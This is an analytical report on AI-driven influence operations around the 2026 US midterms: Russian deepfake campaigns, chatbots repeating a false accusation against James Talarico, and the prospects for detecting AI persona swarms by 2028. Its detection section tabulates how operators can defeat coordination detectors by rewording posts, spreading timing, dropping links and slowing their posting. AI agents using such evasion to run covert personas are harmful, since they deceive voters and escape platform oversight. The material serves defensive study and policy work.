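The midterms of 3 November 2026 gave operators a chance to use a swarm on American voters two years before the forecast election. WIRED paraphrased Jonas Kunst as expecting no massive impact. The University of British Columbia's press office called the next election a possible proving ground for swarms, and a later rewrite changed this to a "first real test". Both could have been right, since operators could use swarms without having a massive impact.

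By early December 2026, nobody appears to have published evidence of a malicious AI swarm in the midterms. Researchers did find plenty of AI-made content, but people can post that themselves. The 2028 forecast is about accounts that AI runs, and such an account could share only genuine news.

### Fake celebrities and inflated view counts

In early September, fabricated clips of well-known actors and musicians attacking Democrats began to appear on X. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) covers 16 of them, using information from Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots. On 11 and 12 September, at least eight posts carried two videos each. The clips had CNN's logo, and in most of them a celebrity claimed to be unable to vote for Democrats anymore after learning something disturbing about the party. A few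 attacked individual candidates, including Roy Cooper, who was running for the Senate in North Carolina.

Antibot4Navalny attributes the posts to Matryoshka, a Russian operation. According to The Insider, Matryoshka creates many profiles that pose as ordinary people, news outlets or think tanks and imitate local ways of speaking. It then posts identical content on several platforms at the same time. The profiles slightly resemble swarm personas, but identical content is typical of an older botnet.

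The view counts were misleading too. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg investigation of 16 October, which found that the operators used an "army of bots" to inflate them. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), also citing Bloomberg, reports that a clip could gain up to 200,000 views in its first hour, after which the count stopped rising, and that the posts drew almost no likes or reposts.

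The bots apparently did little more than raise the view count. If 200,000 people had really watched a film star denounce a political party, some of them would have argued about it. An operator with a working swarm would presumably have had its personas discuss the clips, disagree over details and pass them on to friends. The campaign is therefore some evidence that at least one experienced Russian network either had no swarm in September 2026 or chose not to use it.

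Meduza's headline cites US intelligence in attributing the celebrity clips to Russia, but the article supports a narrower claim. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, Democrats on the Senate and House intelligence committees, told Politico that a classified report they had received that week described Moscow using AI tools to spread disinformation and undermine trust in candidates and elections. In Meduza's account, neither mentions the celebrity clips, so the evidence linking them to Russia comes mainly from Antibot4Navalny's work.

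### The false video about James Talarico

A second Russian operation appears to have reached more people with far fewer videos. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video on X showed a supposed former student falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexual assault. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* puts the audience at more than 850,000 in the first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. By 23 October, Meduza was reporting more than 1.3 million views for a single post. The second figure may be higher only because it is later. Neither source establishes how many of the views came from real people, a reasonable question after the celebrity clips.

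Researchers at Clemson University and at Graphika and Alethea, two companies that investigate online manipulation, linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian network with reported ties to military intelligence. In *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by MPR News, Darren Linvill of Clemson gave as one reason that the accounts sharing the new material had also shared earlier Storm-1516 videos. That is decent evidence of a common network, though less conclusive than internal records would be. The Russian Embassy didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press, and it has previously denied interfering in American elections.

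Linvill also thought Storm-1516 was the likely source of a fake newscast about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio. The newscast used the name and picture of a former Brown intern, who told the Associated Press that the claims attributed to her were completely made up. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, concluded that AI had probably generated or altered both videos. He considered the one about Brown "fairly low-tech". X removed the original posts, but copies were still online on 27 October, some with hundreds of shares.

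The method dates back to at least 2024, when Storm-1516 made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president. Both times the operators relied on one shocking claim, a convincing face and other people to share it. AI probably made the Talarico video cheaper to produce, but no published analysis shows that AI agents ran the accounts behind it.

### How Google's and Microsoft's tools repeated the claim

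AI did help spread the Talarico story in a way the operators may not have planned. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview (the summary above its search results) and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the accusation.

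Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations analysis and once directed the government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, attributes the failure to a "data void". For the first hours after someone invents a story, the false story may be the only material on its subject, because journalists haven't yet published a correction. Brandt thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from this by accident.

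The tools most likely picked up the claim from the live web, since one day is too short to train a new model. This was probably simpler than the tampering with training data that the *Science* paper warns about.

Tests of how often this happens have had different results. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters asked popular chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all of them rejected the premise. But a July report from the British think tank Demos described tests in which chatbots cited a propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries, according to *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026). The age of the story may explain some of the gap, since NPR used false claims that fact-checkers had already examined, while nobody had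 yet had much time to examine the one about Talarico.

The number of voters who encountered the claim this way is unknown. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. But people can also read an AI summary without asking for one. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (Xinhua, 2026) reports a survey by a political consultants' foundation that implies about 40% of voters had received election details from AI search summaries. Most of them were presumably looking up something other than Talarico.

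### AI in the campaigns' own advertising

Much of the AI-made material in the midterms came from American campaigns. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, put spending on AI-made advertisements at $137 million in *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), released on 15 October. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the total covers 220 advertisements made at least partly with AI tools. That averages about $620,000 each, most of which probably paid for airtime and online placement, since making a clip with AI costs very little.

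Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), dated 4 September, reports 164 such advertisements, up from 33 in May, and just under $80 million in spending. The group looked for AI disclaimers, followed news reports about particular advertisements and watched for visuals that seemed artificial. These methods could easily miss a well-made fake without a disclaimer, and the group regards its total as an undercount. Xinhua puts comparable spending in the 2024 cycle at $50,000. Closer attention to AI could explain some of the increase, but is unlikely to explain most of it.

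More than 80% of the AI-generated ads came from Republican campaigns or allied committees, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). Many placed an opponent next to an unpopular figure. One showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that over 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice that AI had made them.

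These advertisements were open campaigning, though voters might reasonably object to them. A known advertiser paid to show people a message, and nobody pretended that it came from thousands of unconnected citizens. The advertisers often hid their use of AI, but not their identity. The $137 million shows that American campaigns are no longer reluctant to use generative AI, but it is not evidence for a forecast about swarms.

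Campaign text messages came a little closer to the forecast swarms. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns that experimented with AI texting to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. Software that reads a voter's answer and writes the next message does part of what an AI agent in a swarm would do. A campaign that texts voters in its own name isn't faking a crowd, but it gains practice with tools that a less scrupulous consultant could use under invented names.

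| Case | Dates | Reported reach | Attribution | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity videos | From early September 2026 | Up to 200,000 views in the first hour, inflated by bots | Matryoshka, according to Antibot4Navalny | Made the clips |
| Talarico video | 20 October 2026 | Over 850,000 views in a day; later over 1.3 million for one post | Storm-1516, according to Graphika, Alethea and Clemson researchers | Probably made the video; chatbots then repeated the claim |
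| Brown video | Late October 2026 | No total published | Probably Storm-1516, according to Linvill | Probably made or altered part of it |
| 220 campaign advertisements | Counted by 15 October 2026 | Over $137 million in spending; no audience total | Campaigns, committees and other political advertisers | Made or altered images and video |

### What officials and researchers said before the vote

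People familiar with US intelligence told Drozdiak for a mid-October Bloomberg report that Russia had been the most aggressive foreign power, and that China and Iran were also active. Their aims seemed to differ. Russian operators tried to discredit individual lawmakers who had supported Ukraine, Chinese operators concentrated on races that mattered to US policy on China, and Iranian operators tried to weaken faith in the electoral system. The same people had seen no evidence that foreign operators were targeting voting equipment or trying to interfere with the count.

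Foreign operators were certainly using AI to make fake videos about American candidates. Their newest methods included using ChatGPT and Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns abroad, and US officials and researchers worried that they might do the same to the midterms. But less than three weeks before the vote, Drozdiak wrote that it "wasn't clear they were currently doing so". The headline, that the three countries "harness AI" for midterm disinformation, is easy to read as a stronger claim.

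Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued that foreign governments had probably used AI to try to influence the midterms, since Russia had used chatbots to spread its claims in Europe and had no obvious reason to spare the United States. That is a sensible guess about motive, but it isn't evidence of an operation. Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue discussed AI agents more directly. Agents can now handle reconnaissance, content and distribution in one campaign, and he expected this to make Russia, China and Iran better at influence work, but he didn't claim to have caught any of them using agents this way in the midterms.

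Other researchers stressed that the activity looked familiar. On 23 October, Bond (2026) reported in *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* that Kremlin-backed groups were again using tactics from earlier elections. This fits the Talarico video and most of what researchers published about Matryoshka.

The main exception is the Iranian accounts that posed as Americans hostile to the Republican Party. Anonymous officials said AI agents ran these accounts, which would mean that agents talked to American voters before the midterms. Meta, however, described a much smaller role for AI.

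Fewer federal officials were looking for such campaigns than in 2024. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* describes how the Trump administration scaled back its work against foreign disinformation. In *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, DiMolfetta (2026) cites sources who said federal cooperation with states and companies had also weakened. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had publicly identified Russian fakes in past elections, didn't respond when the Associated Press asked about the Talarico and Brown videos.

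### What has appeared since the vote

A month after the vote, no platform, AI company, intelligence body or academic observatory appears to have reported a swarm in the midterms. That is early for a thorough review, and the reports most likely to describe a swarm may not have been written yet. The most detailed company reports on influence operations in 2026, from Meta in August and OpenAI in October, both came out before the election.

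*After the Vote*, Jared Holt's review for the monitoring company Open Measures, came out on 24 November. On election day, Holt and his colleagues saw thousands of accounts spread reports of power cuts and faulty machines at polling stations and suggest that someone had arranged these problems to keep Republicans from voting. Many of the same accounts later called the results statistically implausible. The rumours faded after President Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results, and they revived only weakly when he later questioned the voting machines.

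Holt describes an accusation spread by well-known accounts and communities that had promoted similar stories about earlier elections. They lost interest when a politician they trusted changed the subject. They behaved like real political supporters, though thousands of accounts making the same accusation within hours might look like a swarm to an alarmed observer. The team was watching mainly for threats and unrest, so it might not have examined who or what ran each account.

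Bode and Groome published their article on 19 November, but it reports on a meeting that researchers and policy experts held a few days before the vote. Much of the discussion was about election offices and the accuracy of chatbots' answers, so the article can't serve as a post-election search for AI-run accounts.

Official findings will probably take much longer. *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) reported in September 2026 on a classified review of the 2024 election that the agencies had completed the year before. They found that Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns but none had successfully interfered. The public version of the 2022 midterm review is dated December 2023, 13 months after the vote. With a similar delay, a public review of the 2026 midterms would arrive around the end of 2027, if the government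 publishes one.

In *2026 The First AI Election*, a 10 November post on a conservative blog, Sundance (2026) claimed to have found something like a swarm, accusing the Democrats of using the American Accountability Network to spread messages through AI agents. Sundance imagines 1,000 "parent" agents directing 50,000 "sub-agents" that praise chosen posts around the clock. This is a fair sketch of how a swarm might work, but the post contains no accounts, records or other evidence that this one existed.

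Sundance's main witness, the Democratic commentator Van Jones, contradicts the claim. He said on television that the network consisted of tens of thousands of people, "not bots", who had coordinated to make living costs the main issue. If Jones was right, the network would not meet the *Science* definition, because people and not AI controlled the accounts, though people may still want to know more about a large, organised campaign that its own supporters say went unnoticed.

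### How much the midterms support Kunst

The first half of Kunst's forecast, that swarms would have no massive impact in 2026, has held up so far. Researchers have found no swarm, and the fakes they found mostly attacked Democrats. Open Measures notes that Democrats did better than the polls had suggested and won both chambers of Congress, so it would be hard to argue that the fakes transformed the election in the Republicans' favour.

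But the result can't show that they had no effect, because some Democrats might have won by more without them. Someone could claim, with equally little evidence, that the Iranian accounts caused the Republicans' losses. As Drozdiak points out, a campaign that tries to change views on a subject such as Ukraine aid may have no visible effect on any particular race.

Kunst also deserves only modest credit for this half of the forecast, because it was the safer half. A sceptic who thought swarms would never matter would have predicted quiet midterms too, so that result does little to show which of them is right.

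A rough calculation shows how little. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that operators are moving towards swarms and will use one by 2028, and gives 10% to the view that they will keep to older methods. Suppose also that the chance of a swarm in the midterms was 20% on the first view and 5% on the second, as somebody's one-off experiment. Midterms without a swarm then had a chance of 80% on the first view and 95% on the second. The reader's new figure for the first view should be:

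(0.90 × 0.80) ÷ (0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.88

So the reader's estimate should fall from 90% to 88%, or to 89% if only half of such swarms would have become public by December. These inputs are invented, and a reader who had thought a midterm swarm very likely should lower their estimate much more. But for anyone who shared Kunst's view of 2026, the midterms are at most weak evidence against the second half of the forecast.

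How operators used their existing tools may be more informative than the absence of a swarm. Storm-1516 reused a plot from 2024, and Matryoshka used bots to raise view counts. This supports Inga Trauthig's argument that propagandists keep using methods they know even when newer ones are available. It weakens the prediction that swarms will appear as soon as the technology allows, but not the prediction that someone will try one over the next two years.

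Israel's national election is a more useful precedent from 2026 than the US midterms. IntelEye, a private company, used roughly 1,000 accounts run by AI agents in the Israeli election. The midterms produced no confirmed case on that scale, and no government or campaign had yet been shown to use the method widely in an American election.

### Why a presidential election is different

Americans in the midterms voted for all 435 House seats, about a third of the Senate and many state offices. An operator had to choose among hundreds of contests, each with its own candidates and local arguments. A persona with a detailed life in Ohio would have been useful against Sherrod Brown but almost useless against James Talarico in Texas. Matryoshka avoided this problem by attacking the whole Democratic Party, but such a vague message lacks the local detail that is supposed to make a swarm convincing.

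If no swarm appears in the 2026 midterms, the chance of one in 2028 may still be higher than that absence suggests. A presidential race has the same main candidates in every state, so an operator could write one set of stories about them and have thousands of personas across the country retell the stories in their own ways, in as many communities as they could enter. A foreign government also has more to gain from influencing a presidential race than a midterm, because the president directs foreign policy and commands the armed forces.

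The midterms may have been an easier target than a presidential race for an operator trying to change a result, which is what the effect claim is about. A few hundred votes can decide a House seat, so a small network in a few local groups might matter more there than a large one would in a presidential race. Local candidates also get less news coverage, which leaves more room for the kind of data void that Brandt describes. In a presidential race, reporters and rival campaigns examine almost everything anyone says about a candidate, and most voters already have firm opinions.

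The 2028 contest will also be longer and more open. The Constitution bars Trump from being elected again, so both parties will have to choose candidates through months of primaries, in which voters can't rely on a party label. An operator could join arguments over the primaries early and keep the same personas for the general election. Operators had less than ten months between the *Science* warning and the midterms, and agent-run campaigns became widely known only in September. Those preparing for 2028 have two full years and can switch to better and cheaper models along the way.

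## Judging whether a swarm would be noticed or stopped before 2028

Nobody has reported an AI swarm in the 2026 midterms, and there may be no reports of one after the 2028 election either. The better investigators are at finding swarms, the more a lack of reports would suggest that none was used. Published tests suggest that investigators could find a campaign that publishes many AI-written posts but might well miss one that publishes few.

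### How investigators find coordinated accounts

Investigators can rarely identify a network from a single account, so they compare accounts. Two unrelated users may link to the same news story by chance, but they are unlikely to share the same 30 links in the same order over a month, each within a minute of the other. Detection software counts how often each pair of accounts matches in timing, wording or links, and compares that count with the number expected from independent users. Investigators suspect a network when a tight cluster of accounts matches more often than expected.

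AI personas weaken these signals because they can word every post differently, spread their posts over the day and leave out shared links. But they still serve a common goal. In the essay that Stuff republished, Menczer argues that agents with different styles often reveal that goal through their timing, their movement around the network and the direction of their stories. Marcus and colleagues give the example of a thousand users who write different things but change subjects together in a way that independent people rarely would.

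Real supporters also act together, and thousands of them may repeat one talking point within an hour of a televised debate. Schroeder and colleagues call the statistical traces of a swarm "imperfect fingerprints" and expect attackers to train their agents to imitate grassroots movements.

### Error rates in 2026 studies

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how much of the signal remains. They collected posts from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran, then added AI-written campaigns of 5 to 20 invented channels. Each invented channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus either one or four that pushed a fictional claim. Because they had planted the campaigns themselves, they knew which channels a detector should find.

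Each score below is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen campaign channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 50%.

| What the detector compares | Campaign it finds | Score | Change by the operator | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Every channel posts the same words | 100% | Each channel rewords the post | 36–53% |
| Timing | All post within five minutes | 95–97% | Posts spread over six hours | 42–54% |
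| Links | Posts share a link | 100% | No link | No better than guessing |
| Meaning | Four campaign posts a day, however worded | 100% | One vague post a day in each persona's own voice | 87% |

Comparing meaning worked even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. It failed when the campaign slowed down, despite a score of 87%. Real channels greatly outnumbered fake ones, and on average only 3% of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the slowed campaign. To catch 80% of the campaign's channels, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the real ones. With ten fake channels and 195 real ones, it would flag 8 channels correctly and about 32 wrongly.

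For the busier campaigns, the detector wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of real channels. On a platform with 100 million real accounts, a 0.3% rate would produce 300,000 false alarms. If the same setting caught 4,000 of a swarm's 5,000 personas, only about 1% of the flagged accounts would belong to the swarm. A platform could narrow the list with information that outsiders don't have, such as which accounts share a device.

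Another approach is to check whether AI wrote the posts. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, trained detectors on pairs of real messages and AI imitations of them in 17 languages. They tested the detectors on fox8, the network of ChatGPT-driven accounts from 2023. On single posts, the best detector scored 72% on the same kind of scale. Averaging the results for each account raised the best score to 99%, because many posts together give stronger evidence than one. Twenty posts per account were enough for about 97%.

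This is progress, since Menczer, who co-wrote the study, says his team's earlier tool couldn't tell the fox8 accounts from people. But the fox8 bots were easy targets, because they had given themselves away and ran on models that are now old. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that a detector that does well on fox8 may struggle with more advanced bots, and they found text from a larger model harder to detect. AI writing also doesn't prove that an account is fake, because many real people use a chatbot to tidy up their posts.

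General-purpose language models asked to spot bots did worse. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026), they missed 39% to 54% of the bots in three older datasets, and 26% to 42% of the accounts they flagged were human. The models were small by late-2026 standards, so newer ones might do better.

These figures can't be combined into a detection rate for 2028. The Telegram study tested channels that broadcast to subscribers, and those channels behave differently from personas chatting in a parents' group. The campaigns in the study also followed a fixed plan. A swarm that changed its behaviour whenever a platform removed some of its accounts would be harder to find.

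### Who has the data to look

Kunst told WIRED in January 2026 that platforms had become more restrictive, so researchers couldn't tell to what extent swarms were already present. Menczer's team found fox8 in mid-2023, shortly before X ended free academic access to its data. A team repeating the search on X today would have to pay or use a much smaller sample. The Telegram study was possible partly because anyone can collect posts from public channels through Telegram's official interface.

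The platforms are the most likely to notice a swarm because they can see devices, login addresses, phone numbers and deleted posts. Meta says it found and removed most of IntelEye's accounts in Israel, and it also removed the Iranian accounts that posed as Americans. Those removals are weak evidence of the overall detection rate, because nobody can count the networks Meta missed.

Platforms also have a financial reason not to search thoroughly for fake accounts because, as Schroeder and colleagues point out, these accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. The researchers want companies to be required to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and to give wrongly flagged users a way to object.

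Researchers have a stronger legal position in Europe. Since October 2025, Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act has let approved researchers apply for internal data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. But the research has to concern risks in the EU, so a team couldn't use the law only to study voters in Pennsylvania. Research on EU risks might still expose an operator who targeted Europeans and Americans with the same network.

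No equivalent federal law appears to be in force in the United States. Marcus and colleagues want a law guaranteeing approved researchers free access, with privacy protections for users. Without such a law, outside investigators in 2028 will depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish.

### Cuts to federal election-security work

The US government used to disrupt some foreign propaganda operations. CNN (2026) reported that weeks before the 2024 election, US military hackers targeted the servers and key staff of at least two Russian companies producing propaganda for American voters. The companies kept posting until election day, but one source said the operation had slowed them down.

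CNN and The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats* describe what has since happened to the main federal bodies.

| Body | Its work on foreign influence | Changes since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | About 30 people, who told platforms what foreign spies were doing on their sites | The attorney general dissolved it in February 2025 |
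| State Department's Global Engagement Center | Published intelligence on foreign propaganda | The administration closed it in April 2025, after Congress let its funding expire |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Warned the public about foreign fakes | ODNI moved its core functions to other offices |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Passed warnings to state and local election offices | Paused its election work in 2025 and lost about 1,000 staff, over a third of the total |
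| Cyber Command and the National Security Agency | Disrupted foreign operators | In May 2026, expected to revive their joint election group |

The administration accused these programmes of censoring Americans, and ODNI called the Foreign Malign Influence Center redundant. Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, told CNN he was confident that the agencies could still detect foreign operations and warn policymakers. The FBI said it still pursues foreign influence cases. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that moving the ODNI center's duties to several offices has fragmented the work.

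Officials also disagree about how much federal help remains. Three Democratic senators complained in a letter, published in June by Senator Warner's office (2026), that the government had stopped funding a centre through which election offices shared information about threats. CISA told NPR for *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (2026) that it still offered free services on request. Paul Lux, a Republican election supervisor in Florida, described "radio silence" when his office contacted the agency. Some support had returned by late September, but it came too late for some officials, according to DiMolfetta's *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* (2026). The day before the midterms, Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quoted a New York Times report that CISA would be "largely absent" on election day.

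CISA may shrink further before 2028. Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, reported that President Trump's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million from the agency, which could mean 900 more layoffs. Senator Mark Warner says the proposal would also eliminate any remaining election-security staff, according to MeriTalk. But Congress decides spending, and Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so the cuts may not go through as proposed.

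The end of the FBI task force probably hurts the chances of noticing a swarm more than the cuts at CISA do. Much of CISA's election work concerned voting systems and help for local officials. The task force shared intelligence about foreign operators with the companies that could see their accounts, and it is much easier for a platform to find those accounts when it knows whom to look for than when it has to search through 100 million accounts.

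Independent researchers still investigate influence operations. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that such researchers linked the fake Talarico video to a known Russian group. That video was public, shocking and similar to the group's earlier work, and the operators of a good swarm would try to avoid all three traits.

### What finding nothing would show

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a swarm was active in the 2028 campaign, and investigators report nothing. Assume there are no false alarms, so nobody reports a swarm that didn't exist. If *p* is the reader's first estimate and *d* is the chance that investigators would have found a real swarm, the new estimate is:

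*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

With a 30% chance of detection, this gives 0.35 ÷ 0.85, or about 41%. With a 90% chance, it gives 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%. The table shows the results for other starting points.

| First estimate | After silence, 30% detection | After silence, 60% detection | After silence, 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 9% |
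| 90% | 86% | 78% | 47% |

Someone who started at 90% could therefore still think a swarm about as likely as not after a thorough search found nothing.

More investigators would help only if they looked in different ways. If two independent teams each had a 30% chance of detecting a swarm, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 51%. If neither found one, a 50% estimate that a swarm existed would fall to 33%. But if both teams ran the same software on the same public posts, they would tend to miss the same swarm, so the second team would add very little.

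The assumption about false alarms matters more when someone reports a swarm. If investigators had a 30% chance of finding a real swarm and a 10% chance of announcing one that didn't exist, a report would raise a 50% estimate only to 75%. This is another reason for the deployment test to require two confirmations.

A single detection rate also hides the difference between busy and quiet swarms. Suppose the reader's 50% is split evenly between the two, and investigators would find 90% of busy swarms but only 10% of quiet ones. If no swarm is reported, the chance of a busy swarm falls from 25% to about 3%, while the chance of a quiet one rises from 25% to 30%, for a total of 33%. These rates are invented, but the Telegram study found a similar contrast.

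### Whether the forecast can be proved wrong

Defenders of the forecast can always say that a swarm was there and nobody saw it, but this makes the forecast unfalsifiable only if the chance of detection is zero. In that case, a search that finds nothing leaves a 50% estimate at 50%.

A real operator would find it hard to hide so completely. Someone has to buy the accounts, pay for computing, manage the staff and report to a client, and any of these can leave evidence even if the posts look perfect. The GoLaxy documents leaked, a hacker broke into Doublespeed, and a co-founder of IntelEye admitted what his company had done. None of these disclosures depended on anyone spotting a suspicious pattern in the posts. A swarm in 2028 could come to light in the same ways, and the deployment test allows nearly 14 months after the election for evidence to emerge.

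The forecast could be wrong, but it would be much easier to prove than to disprove. One good set of server records could prove that a swarm existed, while even a hundred reviews that found nothing would only make that less likely. The same is true of most claims that something happened somewhere.

The sceptic would be right to object if anyone treated silence as evidence that the swarm was sophisticated. In the formula, silence can never raise the overall estimate. If forecasters publish their estimate of the detection rate before the election, they can't lower it afterwards to rescue the forecast. Kunst at least mentioned the lack of platform access in the same interview as his forecast, months before the midterms, so he wasn't excusing a prediction that had already failed.

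### The safeguards the authors propose

Of the safeguards that Schroeder and colleagues propose, five would matter most for 2028.

Under continuous detection, platforms would scan live traffic for unlikely coordination, and outsiders would audit the results. This would replace the usual practice of removing fake accounts in batches, often after a campaign has spread. The software would look for accounts that falsely appear independent, regardless of whether their claims are true. The main weaknesses are false alarms and attackers who adapt. Part of the system exists as of late 2026. Meta publishes reports on the networks it removes, and the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to have their compliance independently audited each year. No published audit appears to measure how many AI personas a platform's detectors miss.

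In a simulated stress test, researchers would release a practice swarm into an artificial social network to see which defences fail. Some researchers, including Olejnik and colleagues, already run such simulations. The main weakness is that the simulated people can write too much alike. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated one of their tests inside a simulated Telegram, the AI agents playing ordinary channels all reacted to the same news in similar words, and their posts overlapped about 40 times as much as real channels' posts did. The detector that compares meaning fell from a perfect score to about 60%. A platform that tuned its detectors in such a simulation might make them worse. Adding planted campaigns to real posts, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did in their main test, avoids this problem.

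The same result suggests that a campaign will be harder to pick out on real platforms if more people let AI write their posts, because ordinary users will sound more alike. Real people whom a campaign persuades may also start to look like part of it. In the simulation, the detector wrongly flagged several ordinary channels that had picked up the campaign's claims.

Proof of personhood would give each user a digital credential that shows they are a unique human without revealing who they are. Marcus and colleagues would require it for interactions that reach many people. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, already issues such a credential after scanning a person's irises, but no major social network appears to require one for posting. Schroeder and colleagues list several weaknesses, including that millions of people online have no identification, biometric scans threaten privacy,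 and attackers can hijack verified accounts.

Operators could also rent credentials from real people, but their costs would rise sharply. At a hypothetical $20 each, 5,000 credentials would cost $100,000, compared with about $500 to verify the same number of accounts on X by phone. A government could easily pay $100,000, but a small consultancy might not.

An AI Influence Observatory would be a network of universities, charities and international bodies that agree on standards of evidence and publish verified reports of incidents. It would be well placed to be one of the two confirming organisations in 2028, but nobody appears to have set one up. Groups such as Graphika, the Clemson researchers and Menczer's Observatory on Social Media at Indiana University do some of this work, but they lack a common standard and have limited access to data. Menczer says the administration has also cut funding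 for research on such campaigns.

To cut revenue from fake engagement, platforms would have to refuse to pay for content spread by a swarm and ignore fake likes when ranking posts. The authors also want platforms to publish audited figures for bot traffic. Withholding payment would do little to stop a foreign government, which isn't running a swarm to earn advertising money. Ignoring fake likes could hurt any operator, because those likes would no longer bring a larger audience, but this works only if the platform can tell which likes are fake. Current incentives often work against these measures. Menczer says platforms pay for engaging content whether or not it is real.

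Two other countermeasures carry more obvious risks. "AI shields" would label posts that probably came from a swarm and let users hide them, but a swarm could file false reports to get its opponents labelled. Governments or others could deploy openly labelled AI agents to answer a swarm's claims. Schroeder and colleagues call this "perhaps the most perilous countermeasure", since a government could use the same agents to promote itself or suppress dissent.

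### Laws that already apply

At least one American law covers AI personas in election campaigns. Since July 2019, California has banned using a bot to influence a vote by misleading a person in the state about its artificial identity. Operators who clearly disclose the bot do not break the law. The ban covers accounts whose posts are all, or almost all, automated, so it might not cover a network in which employees approve each post. The law does not require platforms to look for such bots.

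A Federal Trade Commission rule has prohibited the sale of fake followers and views since October 2024, but only where buyers could use them to misrepresent their influence for a commercial purpose. The rule might therefore not cover political campaigns. No federal law appears to require labels on AI-run political accounts in general, though Congress could still pass one before November 2028.

The EU's AI Act includes duties to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark AI-generated content, both originally due to start in August 2026. These duties will affect companies that want to stay in business in Europe, but an operator in Tehran who has downloaded an open model and removed its safeguards will presumably ignore them. Such laws are more useful for punishing a domestic consultancy afterwards than for stopping a foreign swarm during a campaign.

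### Political will and the risk of abuse

Two outside experts whom WIRED interviewed doubted that governments would act. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, thought the political climate might be unfriendly to observatories that monitor online discussion. Nina Jankowicz saw very little political will to deal with the harms of AI. In 2022 she led a disinformation board at the Department of Homeland Security, which the Biden administration suspended within weeks, after critics called it a "Ministry of Truth". Marcus and colleagues also use that phrase, saying that their observatory must not become one.

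Schroeder and colleagues are not much more optimistic. They note that politicians may not want to restrict a tool that helps their own campaigns, and that technology companies fear a partisan backlash. Federal policy during 2026 mostly supports their view. A Democratic Congress may be more sympathetic to restrictions from January 2027, but Trump can veto its bills until after the 2028 election.

A government that acted could also do harm. Schroeder and colleagues warn that politicians could use badly designed mandates to punish selected platforms, or that officials could enforce them with bias. The Telegram study shows how enforcement might be biased even without bad intentions. At the setting that caught 80% of the quiet campaign, the detector wrongly flagged 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels and 27% of channels aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and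 none of the Israeli ones. Some groups were very small (there were only eight Israeli channels), so the exact rates are uncertain. The detector flagged channels that repeated the same sources, which some political communities do more than others.

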